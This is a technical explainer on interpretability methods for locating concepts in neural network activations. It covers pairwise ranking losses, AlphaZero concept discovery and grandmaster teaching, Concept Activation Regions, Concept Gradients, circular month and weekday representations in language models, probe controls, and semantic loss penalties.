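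People who can't put a number on how striped a cloth is may still be able to tell which of two cloths is more striped. Comparisons of this kind need no scale at all, and any set of ratings can supply them. Let $\hat c_i$ be the predicted strength of the concept in example $i$. For every pair in which $i$ has the higher label, the pairwise ranking loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat c_i-\hat c_j).$$

When the two predictions are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when $\hat c_i$ is ahead by 1 and to 0.13 when it is ahead by 2, but rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in the wrong order, since widening a gap that is already large reduces the loss very little.

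With $\hat c=v\cdot z$, the gap between examples $i$ and $j$ is $v\cdot(z_i-z_j)$, so fitting $v$ amounts to logistic regression on differences between activations. An offset would cancel out, so the loss can be used to order examples but doesn't determine which of them deserve a rating of 2. Determining that requires thresholds or some other loss on the individual ratings.

The problem of filters and patterns remains when we use order instead of amounts. In the earlier example with $z_1=c+d$ and $z_2=d$, where $c$ is the strength of the stripes and $d$ the background, only the direction (1, −1) orders every pair correctly by stripes. This is the same filter that gave a false sensitivity of −1. For sensitivities, a better choice would be the average of $z_i-z_j$ over all pairs in which input $i$ has a higher rating than input $j$. The differences in background cancel on average, leaving a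 vector along (1, 0). Like the covariance pattern, this works only if stripes and background are independent.

*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added the pairwise loss to a concept bottleneck model that grades essays and short answers. The model rates each text on seven or eight concepts, such as factual correctness or use of evidence, and computes the grade from those ratings. Three experts wrote the rating scales, which have five levels per concept for essays and three for short computer-science answers and answers to reading-comprehension questions. Two language models applied the scales to the training texts, and the experts reviewed the labels and settled inconsistent cases.

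For each concept, the model outputs a probability for every level. An ordinary classification loss compares these probabilities with the label but ignores the order of the levels. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compute the expected level, $\hat c=\sum_m m\,p_m$, and apply the pairwise loss to it. They form the pairs within batches of eight texts and skip pairs with equal ratings. Eight texts make 28 pairs, but only seven pairs remain if all but one of the texts have the same rating.

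The expected level still treats the steps between levels as equal. A text equally likely to be at level 1 or level 3 gets an expected level of 2, just like a text that is certainly at level 2. The range of levels also limits how low the loss can go. On a three-level scale, two expected levels can differ by at most 2, so the loss never falls below 0.13. For two texts at neighbouring levels, perfect predictions still give a loss of 0.31. The model could reduce this by moving the lower prediction below its correct value, but that would increase the classification loss.

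With the text encoder RoBERTa, the complete REC-CBM model graded 64.2% of the essays correctly, compared with 62.0% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. REC-CBM also differs from that model in ways other than the ranking loss, including a separate mechanism for finding passages relevant to each concept and a step that corrects errors in the predicted ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the components one at a time. Removing the ranking loss lowered grading accuracy on at least two of the three datasets, but by less than removing the passage-finding mechanism did.

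Removing both nearly halved performance on the reading-comprehension answers, leaving it well below that of an ordinary bottleneck model. The remaining model was essentially an ordinary bottleneck with the error-correction step added, so that step probably hurt performance on its own. The drop is therefore weak evidence for the ranking loss, and these comparisons measure the final grades rather than the order of the concept ratings. The ranking loss seems to help a little in this setting.

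### The sparsest vector that satisfies every comparison

A comparison can also be a strict requirement. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, took this approach to AlphaZero. They collect pairs of activations in which the concept should be stronger in $z^+$ than in $z^-$, and solve

$$\min_v\;\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z^+\ge v\cdot z^-\ \text{ for every pair.}$$

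Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sparse penalty from the AlphaZero regressions, which leaves most weights at zero. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Taken literally, the formula always has the same answer. The vector $v=0$ makes both sides of every inequality zero and has the smallest possible sum of weights. The usual way to exclude it is a margin, for instance

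$$v\cdot(z^+-z^-)\ge 1 .$$

Suppose two pairs have activation differences of (2, 1) and (3, −1). The sparsest solution with a margin of 1 is $v=(0.5,\,0)$, which gives gaps of 1 and 1.5. A margin of 2 would double the vector without changing its direction, so the size of the margin is arbitrary. One could instead fix the scale of $v$ by requiring the average gap to equal 1. Requiring $v$ to have length 1 would also exclude the zero vector, but it would make the problem non-convex.

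The preprint states its formula without a margin or a fixed scale, and names only a standard solver. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), prints the same inequality. Schut and colleagues must have excluded the zero vector, because they used the vectors they found to choose chess positions. Anyone who repeats the method from the formula has to add a condition that excludes the zero vector.

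For concepts present in a single position, the journal article gives an even looser example, which requires only that $v\cdot z\ge 0$ wherever the concept is present. If the layer's activations are never negative, as they are after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, every vector $v$ without negative weights satisfies this condition.

Strict requirements also leave no room for mistakes. If one person ranks A above B and B above C while another ranks C above A, no vector can satisfy all three comparisons with a margin. Without a margin, the inequalities force all three predictions to be equal. The standard remedy lets each pair fall short by an amount $\xi$ and adds the total shortfall to the objective:

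$$\min_{v,\,\xi\ge 0}\;\lVert v\rVert_1+C\sum_{\text{pairs}}\xi_{\text{pair}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot(z^+-z^-)\ge 1-\xi_{\text{pair}} .$$

The factor $C$ sets the size of the penalty for a violation. This version behaves much like the pairwise loss, except that a pair has no effect once its gap reaches 1.

### What happens to a ranking of 30,000 positions

Before looking for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the method on known ones, including Stockfish's continuous scores. They labelled the top-scoring 5% of 30,000 positions as positive and the rest as negative. The position ranked 1,500th therefore has the same label as the one ranked first and the opposite label from the one ranked 1,501st.

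The cut-off discards the order of about 90% of the pairs. The 30,000 different scores order 449,985,000 pairs, but dividing the positions into 1,500 positives and 28,500 negatives leaves only 42.75 million pairs with different labels. The cut-off also brings the method back to yes-or-no labels, because requiring every positive prediction to exceed every negative one is the same as requiring some threshold $t$ to lie between the two groups. With a margin, this amounts to a linear classifier with a sparse penalty and no tolerance for errors, and it needs only 30,000 constraints, one for each position.

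Keeping the whole order need not take much more computation. If the scores are exact and all different, one can sort the positions and require each prediction to exceed the next by at least 1. The first must then exceed the third by at least 2, and so on. These 29,999 constraints imply all of the roughly 450 million pairwise constraints, so the rest can be left out.

This shortcut is less effective when scores are tied. Suppose the 30,000 positions had only 300 different scores, with 100 unordered positions at each. Comparing every position with every position in the next group would take 299 × 100 × 100 = 2.99 million constraints. Learning thresholds between the groups reduces this number. Each position must then fall between the thresholds on either side of its group, which takes two constraints per position, or one in the top and bottom groups, for a total of 59,800. The thresholds play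 the same role as those in the graded-response model.

Noise is a bigger problem, because neighbours in a ranking are the pairs whose order is least certain. Suppose each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true scores of two positions differ by 3, the labels put them in the wrong order about 2% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, the order is wrong 47% of the time. A list of constraints between neighbours would consist almost entirely of such close pairs. It is better to sample random pairs with clearly different scores and allow some constraints to be violated. Extra pairs help because each position then takes part in several comparisons, but 450 million pairs still come from only 30,000 separate measurements.

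Stockfish gives the same position the same evaluation every time, so random error is not a problem, but the layer may not encode the score exactly. McGrath and colleagues found that regression probes could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, but the probes left up to a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's total score unexplained. If no direction in the layer orders all 30,000 positions correctly, the strict version has no solution even with perfect labels.

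Schut and colleagues tested their vectors by counting how many constraints held on held-out examples, and concluded that the method finds good vectors for known concepts from little data. This count needs a baseline, because a vector pointing in a random direction satisfies about half of all pairwise constraints on average. Only strict inequalities should count as satisfied. If equality also counts, the zero vector satisfies every constraint, and a sparse vector's score can be inflated because it gives two positions equal predictions whenever the few activations with nonzero weights are the same in both.

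### Comparisons from AlphaZero's own search

People can't rate examples of a concept that nobody has named, so Schut and colleagues get comparisons from the search that AlphaZero runs before each move. Starting from the current position, the search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and visits promising branches more often. The $z^+$ examples come from AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and the $z^-$ examples come from a line with a clearly lower value estimate or fewer visits.

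At each step $t$ along the two lines, the constraint is

$$v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^- .$$

This suits plans that unfold over several moves, such as bringing a queen to the other side of the board, because the concept has to be stronger throughout the preferred line. Schut and colleagues also allow the reversed inequality, because some plans work by preventing something. If a concept concerns only the side carrying out the plan, they use every second position. They leave out lines with almost equal search scores, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

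A single comparison between two lines is consistent with far too many vectors. Schut and colleagues add inferior lines that branch off after one move of the preferred line, after two, and so on, stopping five moves before its end. Even so, a preferred line of ten moves with five inferior alternatives would give only about 50 inequalities, for a layer with thousands of activations. The sparsity penalty picks one of the many solutions, which is not guaranteed to represent a coherent idea.

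A direction that only encodes "this side is winning" could satisfy many of the constraints, because AlphaZero chooses a line when it estimates a better result from it. Such a direction wouldn't be a new concept. The search labels record which line AlphaZero chose, but not why.

Schut and colleagues filter the vectors with two tests. A concept must be teachable, meaning that another AI system gets better at similar positions after training on examples of it. It must also be novel, which they assess by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games. A concept that captures only a general sense of who is winning should do badly on both tests, although neither was designed specifically to exclude it.

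Schut and colleagues also used the comparison with human games to choose which layers to search. They took 17,184 positions from each source and counted the independent directions that the network's activations occupied at different layers. Activations from AlphaZero's games occupied more directions than those from grandmasters' games at layer 19 and at layer 23, which helps choose the move. The AlphaZero positions occupied fewer directions in the network's input, so greater variety in the positions themselves doesn't explain the difference.

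In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) also found human concepts harder to detect in the late layers of another chess network. Detection accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre was up to 85% in early layers and 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The late layers may hold ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that the detection method misses.

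### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Nobody can read the meaning of a vector in a late layer of AlphaZero from the weights, so Schut and colleagues turn each selected vector into chess puzzles by finding positions whose best lines satisfy the concept's constraints. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks seem ready to attack the black king, and most players would keep up the pressure by capturing with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to begin regrouping on the other side. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

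Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, took part in the study. They first tried to solve puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then tried more puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after the teaching than before it.

That is encouraging, but the result comes from only four people. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Comparing the same players before and after teaching also can't separate learning a concept from general practice with this type of puzzle, or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, then testing them on the same puzzles, would help to separate these explanations. The wording in the journal version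 is accordingly more cautious than in the preprint, with results that "suggest" an improvement.

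## Concepts with many values or curved representations

An object can be square, round or triangular but not two of these at once, and the shapes have no order. Amounts and ranks therefore don't suit a concept like shape. A common workaround is to give each value its own yes-or-no vector, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) suggest for colours in *Concept Activation Regions*.

### Values that exclude one another

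Separate classifiers can contradict each other. Suppose the linear scores $w_k\cdot z+b_k$ for one object are 0.85 for "square", 0.41 for "round" and −2 for "triangular". Three logistic classifiers turn these into probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.12, so the object is classified as both square and round. Another object could score below zero on all three and be assigned no shape. Each classifier learned its own threshold, and the training did not require their answers to be consistent. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a separate classifier for each of the five grades of prostate cancer, so one patient could be assigned both grade 2 and grade 3.

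A single multi-class probe makes the values compete:

$$P(k\mid z)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}}{\sum_m e^{w_m\cdot z+b_m}} .$$

The same three scores now give probabilities of 0.59, 0.38 and 0.03. These always add up to 1, so the object gets one most likely shape. CME, a method that learns concepts from a few labels, also predicts one value for each concept of this kind. The probe can only predict values on its list, so a star-shaped object needs an extra value such as "other".

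In a multi-class probe, adding the same vector to every $w_k$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so $w_{\text{square}}$ alone is not a well-defined direction. The difference $w_{\text{square}}-w_{\text{round}}$ is well defined, and moving along it raises the odds of "square" against "round". A sensitivity score computed with this difference compares those two shapes.

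*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) also works with pairs of values, here handwritten digits. For each pair, Walker finds examples of the two digits that mark the boundary between them, takes the differences between their activations, and fits a vector that points in nearly the same direction as these differences. In a small digit-recognition network, this vector almost always raised the target digit's score more than a CAV for the same pair did. Walker also tested whether the vectors from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1 add up to the vector from 3 to 1. Boundary vectors passed this test much more often than CAVs trained separately for each pair. Differences between the vectors of one multi-class probe pass it automatically, because $(w_1-w_2)+(w_2-w_3)=w_1-w_3$. The network was trained to tell these digits apart, so the results may not carry over to concepts it was not trained to separate.

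### Regions instead of half-spaces

A linear probe can fail even when the network separates its classes perfectly. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer with two activations puts tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The striped animals and the plain ones both average to (0, 0), so the difference between the averages gives no direction for "striped".

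Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region of activation space, which can consist of several separate parts. They start with a kernel, a function that measures how close two sets of activations are. With a Gaussian kernel, the closeness is

$$\kappa(z,z')=e^{-\gamma^2\lVert z-z'\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance. The concept density at $z$ is the average closeness to the $N$ positive examples minus the average closeness to the $N$ negative ones:

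$$\rho(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(z,z_n^{+})-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(z,z_n^{-}).$$

With $\gamma=1$ and one example of each animal, the density is 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.48 at the lion and the cow. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the same kernel and call the area on its "yes" side a Concept Activation Region. The classifier keeps only the examples it needs to draw the boundary. One could instead define the region as all points with positive density, but computing the density requires comparing each new input with every example.

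They compared regions with CAVs on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species. For each concept, they used 200 positive and 200 negative examples for training and 100 others for testing. The regions were substantially more accurate than the CAVs, especially in later layers. At the second-to-last layer of the bird network, the regions classified 93% of the test images correctly on average. On the digits, accuracy stopped improving at about 200 examples of each kind, which is several times as many as people often collect for a CAV.

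Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. Its correlation with the share of the class that really shows the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the TCAV score. But the comparison favours regions, because the TCAV score isn't designed to estimate how common a concept is. The TCAR score doesn't involve the network's output, so if a network ignores wing colour when it identifies crows, "black wings" should still have a high TCAR score for crows but an unremarkable TCAV score.

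Membership of a region also doesn't measure how strongly a concept applies, because the classifier outputs only 1 or 0. The density varies continuously, but it depends on how close an input is to the examples. Suppose bolder stripes move a photograph of a tiger from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The density drops from 0.48 to 0.0002 because no example lies nearby. If most of the positive photographs showed faint stripes, the density would be highest for faint stripes. Estimating how strongly a concept applies requires fitting a function, possibly nonlinear, to measured labels.

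### Concept Gradient

In the animal example, the direction of "more striped" depends on the starting point. The function $g(z)=z_1z_2$ equals 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is $(z_2,z_1)$. The gradient is (1, 1) at the tiger and (−1, −1) at the zebra, which are opposite directions.

Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Gradients*, use such local directions to extend the sensitivity score. They train a nonlinear function $g$ to predict the concept from the activations, and write $f(z)$ for the class score that the rest of the network computes from the same activations. A small step $\delta$ changes the concept by about $\nabla g\cdot\delta$ and the class score by about $\nabla f\cdot\delta$. Many different steps change the concept by the same amount, because one can always add a movement at right angles to $\nabla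 g$. Bai and colleagues choose the shortest. Per unit of change in the concept, it is

$$\delta=\frac{\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\qquad\text{since}\qquad \nabla g\cdot\delta=1,$$

and the class score changes along it at the rate

$$\mathrm{CG}(z)=\frac{\nabla g(z)\cdot\nabla f(z)}{\lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert^2}.$$

Mathematicians call $\nabla g^{\mathsf T}/\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$ the pseudo-inverse of $\nabla g$. It takes the place of $1/g'$ in the one-dimensional chain rule, where $dy/dc=f'/g'$.

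If the zebra score is $f(z)=-z_1-z_2$, its gradient is (−1, −1) everywhere. The Concept Gradient is 2/2 = 1 at the zebra and −2/2 = −1 at the tiger. Making a zebra more striped therefore raises the zebra score, while making a tiger more striped lowers it because the tiger moves further from the zebras. No single vector could produce both values, since $\nabla f$ is the same at both points.

When $g$ is linear, $g(z)=w\cdot z+b$, its gradient is $w$ everywhere and the formula becomes

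$$\mathrm{CG}(z)=\frac{w\cdot\nabla f(z)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\left(\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\nabla f(z)\right).$$

The part in brackets is the ordinary CAV sensitivity. Dividing it by the length of $w$ doesn't change its sign, so the TCAV score stays the same, but it can change which of two concepts seems more important. Bai and colleagues describe a layer where $c_0=100z_0$, $c_1=z_1$ and the output is $10z_0+z_1$, which equals $0.1c_0+c_1$. The CAV sensitivities are 10 for $c_0$ and 1 for $c_1$, whereas Concept Gradient correctly gives 0.1 and 1.

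Concept Gradient is exact when the output depends on the activations only through the concept. If $f(z)=p(g(z))$ for some function $p$, then $\nabla f=p'\,\nabla g$ and the formula returns $p'$. Otherwise, activations may not follow the shortest step when the concept changes. In the example with stripes and background, where the regression vector is (1, −1), Concept Gradient gives −0.5 for an output that stripes don't affect.

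*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, tested the method on a problem with known answers. The two concepts were sine curves, $c_0=\sin(0.5388\,x_0)$ and $c_1=\sin(0.9198\,x_1)$, and the network had to learn $y=0.3633\,c_0+0.2271\,c_1$. The correct scores are therefore 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and 0.0347 for CAVs at the best of three layers, or typical errors of about 0.06 and 0.19. Part of the gap may come from scale, because a CAV sensitivity isn't expressed per unit of the concept and so doesn't estimate these coefficients directly.

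Concept Gradient is unreliable wherever the concept function is nearly flat, as the same example shows. At $x_1=1.65$, the edge of the range that Bai and colleagues used, the slope of $c_1$ is only 0.05. An error of 0.01 in the network's slope becomes an error of 0.2 in the score, almost as large as the correct score. If $g$ outputs a probability and is trained on yes-or-no labels, it is likely to be flat wherever that probability is close to 0 or 1.

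The correct scores are unknown for real photographs, so Bai and colleagues ranked 112 bird attributes by their scores and measured the share of the bird's actual attributes that were in the top 30. This measure is called recall@30, and a random ranking would get about 0.27. (The published formula divides by 30, but the reported values are possible only when dividing by the number of actual attributes.) For the classifier Inception v3, recall rose from 0.556 with CAVs to 0.612 with Concept Gradient on single images, and from 0.619 to 0.790 on whole species. The average gains over three networks were 7.9 and 21.7 percentage points. However, a method can score well on this test by finding attributes that the bird has, even if the network doesn't rely on them.

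In a study of 1,700 heart-attack patients, Bai and colleagues used complications as concepts to explain a network's predictions of death. Chronic heart failure, which is often deadly, scored 3.27 with Concept Gradient and −1.26 with a CAV. The order of the scores still matches the medical literature only loosely, since rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, scored only 1.62.

### Explaining several concepts at once

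Bird attributes overlap, so it may seem better to compute their effects together. The general formula allows this by putting the gradients of all the concepts into one matrix and taking its pseudo-inverse. Bai and colleagues show what can happen with the output $y=x_0+x_1$ and the concepts $c_0=x_0$ and $c_1=x_0+0.1x_1$. Solving for the inputs gives $x_1=10(c_1-c_0)$, and therefore

$$y=c_0+10(c_1-c_0)=10c_1-9c_0 .$$

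The joint method gives $c_0$ a score of −9, although increasing $x_0$ raises both $c_0$ and the output. Computed separately, the scores are 1 for $c_0$ and 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09 for $c_1$. (The preprint prints 1.01 for the second, apparently by mistake.)

The −9 is correct, but it measures a different effect, that of raising $c_0$ by 1 while holding $c_1$ fixed. This requires $x_1$ to fall by 10, so the output changes by 1 − 10 = −9. With bird attributes, the equivalent would be changing the colour of a bird's wings while keeping its back, tail and 109 other attributes the same, which may require activations that no photograph produces.

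In the preprint's bird experiment, recall@30 was 0.98 with separate scores and 0.31 with joint scores, which was hardly better than a random ranking. (The preprint's recall figures are higher than those in the published version and not comparable with them.) Bai and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each concept separately. Separate scoring is suitable for finding concepts related to a class, but it cannot show which of two overlapping attributes the network relies on.

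### Choosing the layer

To obtain $g$, Bai and colleagues copy the network and train the copy to predict concepts instead of classes. They use the following procedure to decide how much of the copy to retrain:

1. Freeze all of the copied weights.
2. Unfreeze the last layer, train it on the concept labels until it converges, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.
3. Unfreeze the layer before it as well, and train and measure again.
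4. Continue backwards until the accuracy stops improving, then compute both gradients from the activations that enter the retrained part.

Activations near the input contain much redundant information, so $g$ may predict the concept from signals that $f$ ignores. The two gradients then point in different directions even if the network uses the concept. Activations near the output may no longer contain enough information to predict the concept, so the procedure searches for the latest layer whose activations still do. In the published bird experiments, recall was highest with activations from the second-to-last layer, although retraining more layers could make the concept predictions more accurate.

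### Months and weekdays

Training can find the form of $g$, but for some concepts people know it in advance. Months, for example, form a cycle. If they are labelled 1 to 12, December and January are 11 steps apart, although they are neighbours in the calendar.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, studied when ordered concepts form a straight line in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Singh trained small transformers to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order and tested them on items further apart. When a network succeeded, its representations of the items lay close to a line. With 15 items, the correlation between position on the line and rank was 0.96. Singh measured this when the network did best on the test pairs, and the structure weakened as training continued.

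Singh then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an existing language model. The correlation with rank was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 but only 0.41 for months, which Singh attributes to a cycle not fitting on a line. That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is poor evidence for a circle, because 12 points in a perfect circle could give any correlation from 0 to 0.79, depending on the direction of the line through the circle, and 12 points in random order often reach 0.41.

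A better test gives month $m$ the angle $\theta=2\pi m/12$ and the labels $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and the probe fits a separate regression to each coordinate. Neighbouring months, including December and January, are then 0.52 apart, and opposite months are 2 apart. The direction for "later in the year" still changes with the month. It is $(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, which is (−1, 0) in March and (1, 0) in September. A sensitivity score therefore has to use the direction for each input's month, as Concept Gradient does with a curved $g$.

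In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without using labels, by grouping similar entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. They then fitted the two-coordinate probe to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. To keep the probe from overfitting on only 49 weekday questions, they reduced the activations to the five directions of greatest variation.

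They also moved the two circular coordinates to another day's position and set the rest of the activations to their average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing all the activations with those for the other day. But having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model uses it this way. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

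A network can use the circle without doing arithmetic by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The internal signals it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as in decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues if the model reads the starting month from the circle and adds elsewhere.

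Researchers disagree on whether circular labels also allow values between two days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle can represent continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but dispute this interpretation. For clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

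Gupta and colleagues then moved the activations halfway to the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they took a step of the same length in a different direction, which they obtained by comparing "late" with "early" and removing the part along the circle. As sentences became less definite about the day, the activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it, so uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike.

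The two-coordinate probe for weekdays should be read as locating seven separate values, and a label halfway between Monday and Tuesday probably has no counterpart in the model. This may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as hue. Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

### When the probe computes the concept itself

The more flexible a probe is, the less its accuracy reveals about the network. A large enough probe can learn to recognise stripes from raw pixels, without the network under study, or from a layer that preserves most of the information in the pixels. In the procedure of Bai and colleagues, unfreezing every layer would turn $g$ into a new stripe detector, and its accuracy would show only that the photographs contain stripes.

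In the animal example, the two activations could represent only the species. A region around the tigers and zebras would still classify all four animals correctly, because the probe would have learned which species are striped. Something similar could have happened in the bird experiment of Crabbé and van der Schaar, which used the species-wide labels of Koh and colleagues. With these labels, a probe that recognises the species can get all the attributes right without finding any of them in the activations. This would also explain why regions did best in late layers, where the network separates the species most clearly.

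A linear probe can also do this, though in fewer ways. The linear classifiers for cancer grades were right for 90 to 100% of test patients, which Crabbé and van der Schaar take as a strong sign that the network had discovered the grading system. However, doctors calculate the grade from two scores of tumour tissue, and the network received both scores as inputs. The classifiers may therefore have recovered the grades from traces of these scores in the activations.

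Concept Gradient's results can also depend on the choice of the function $g$ that predicts the concept, because functions that predict it about equally well can have different gradients. When Bai and colleagues explained an Inception v3 network, recall@30 was 0.87 with a $g$ of the same architecture, but 0.54 and 0.49 with other architectures. They recommend starting $g$ from the network's own weights because this also helped. But it makes the gradients of $g$ and the network more alike from the outset, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the network uses the concept.

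Testing a probe on held-out data shows whether it has memorised a few labels, but not whether it has learned from many labels to compute the concept properly. Shuffling the labels, as Crabbé and van der Schaar did to test for significance, doesn't show this either, because such a probe also does better with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

More informative controls keep the true labels and change what the probe receives. One can fit the probe to the raw input, as McGrath and colleagues did in chess, or to the activations of an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does as well on these as on the trained activations, the trained activations give it no advantage. To test whether a probe has only memorised which species are striped, one can train it on tigers, lions and cows and test it on zebras. In the animal example, the probe would fail because the zebras lie far from the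 tigers and closer to both the lions and the cows.

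## Adding known relations between concepts

The formula for the multi-class shape probe builds in the fact that every object has exactly one of the listed shapes. Most relations between concepts, such as the fact that all dogs are animals but not vice versa, are harder to build into a formula. Researchers can add such knowledge to training as a penalty, the term $\lambda R(W;K)$ in the general objective. The penalty compares a probe's predictions with each other instead of with a label, so it also works on unlabelled examples.

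### Turning a rule into a penalty

The semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, measures how badly a set of predictions fits a rule. Treat each predicted probability as the chance that a biased coin lands on "yes", and toss all the coins independently. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the rule. For a rule $\alpha$ about $n$ concepts with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is

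$$L(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{x\,\models\,\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i),$$

where the sum runs over every combination $x$ of yes and no answers that satisfies $\alpha$.

Suppose every photograph shows either an indoor or an outdoor scene, and a probe predicts 0.6 for "indoors" and 0.7 for "outdoors". If each label is drawn independently with its predicted probability, the result is "indoors only" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and "outdoors only" with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The rule that exactly one label is true therefore holds with probability 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46, and the loss is −log 0.46 = 0.78.

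If training could move these two predictions freely, both would fall at first, "indoors" faster than "outdoors". Once "indoors" dropped below 0.5, raising "outdoors" would reduce the loss, so "indoors" would end up near 0 and "outdoors" near 1. With this penalty, the concept that starts with the higher prediction ends up near 1, even if it is the wrong one. If the scene is really indoors, the probe would be confidently wrong with a loss close to zero.

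Swapping the two concepts makes no difference to the loss. Predictions of 0.7 for "indoors" and 0.6 for "outdoors" also give 0.78, and a probe that calls every indoor scene "outdoors" and every outdoor scene "indoors" satisfies the rule perfectly. So some labels are still necessary. One correct label would distinguish the right probe from the swapped one, but it wouldn't rule out a probe that divides the photographs by something else, such as whether they contain people. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes this problem in larger systems that combine neural networks with logic. The learned concepts satisfy all the rules but have the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Labelling many examples with every concept helps, but it is expensive.

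An implication such as "striped things are patterned" is even easier to satisfy, because only something striped but unpatterned violates it. Predictions of 0.8 for "striped" and 0.5 for "patterned" satisfy it with probability 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A probe that always predicts 0 for "striped" satisfies it with probability 1, which brings the loss to zero.

Xu and colleagues derive their formula from a list of requirements and prove that it is the only one that meets them all, up to a constant factor. Two ways of writing the same rule always give the same loss. In fuzzy logic, which calculates with degrees of truth, they can give different losses because "striped and striped" can be less true than "striped". An ordinary label can also be written as a rule. The rule "this photograph is striped" gives a loss of $-\log p$, the usual classification loss.

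However, treating the predictions as independent coin flips penalises the model even when its uncertainty is justified. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that nobody can tell whether the scene is indoors. Predictions of 0.5 for both concepts would be accurate, but two independent coin flips break the rule half the time, so the loss is 0.69. With almost any small difference between the predictions, training on this loss then pushes them towards 0 and 1. If the concept labels record confidence, and 0.5 is a legitimate label, the penalty pushes predictions away from 0.5 even when that is the correct value.

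### What rules add when labels are few

Xu and colleagues tested the rule "exactly one of ten classes" on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (FASHION). They trained ordinary networks with labels for some of the images, and used the rule to learn from the rest as well. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly:

| Labelled images | Digits, labels only | Digits, with the rule | Clothing, labels only | Clothing, with the rule |
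|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 | 69.45 | 86.74 |
| 1,000 | 94.26 | 98.78 | 80.94 | 89.67 |
| All | 99.34 | 99.36 | 89.87 | 89.81 |

With 100 labels, the rule reduced the error rate on digits from 21.5% to 1.6%. With all the labels, it made practically no difference.

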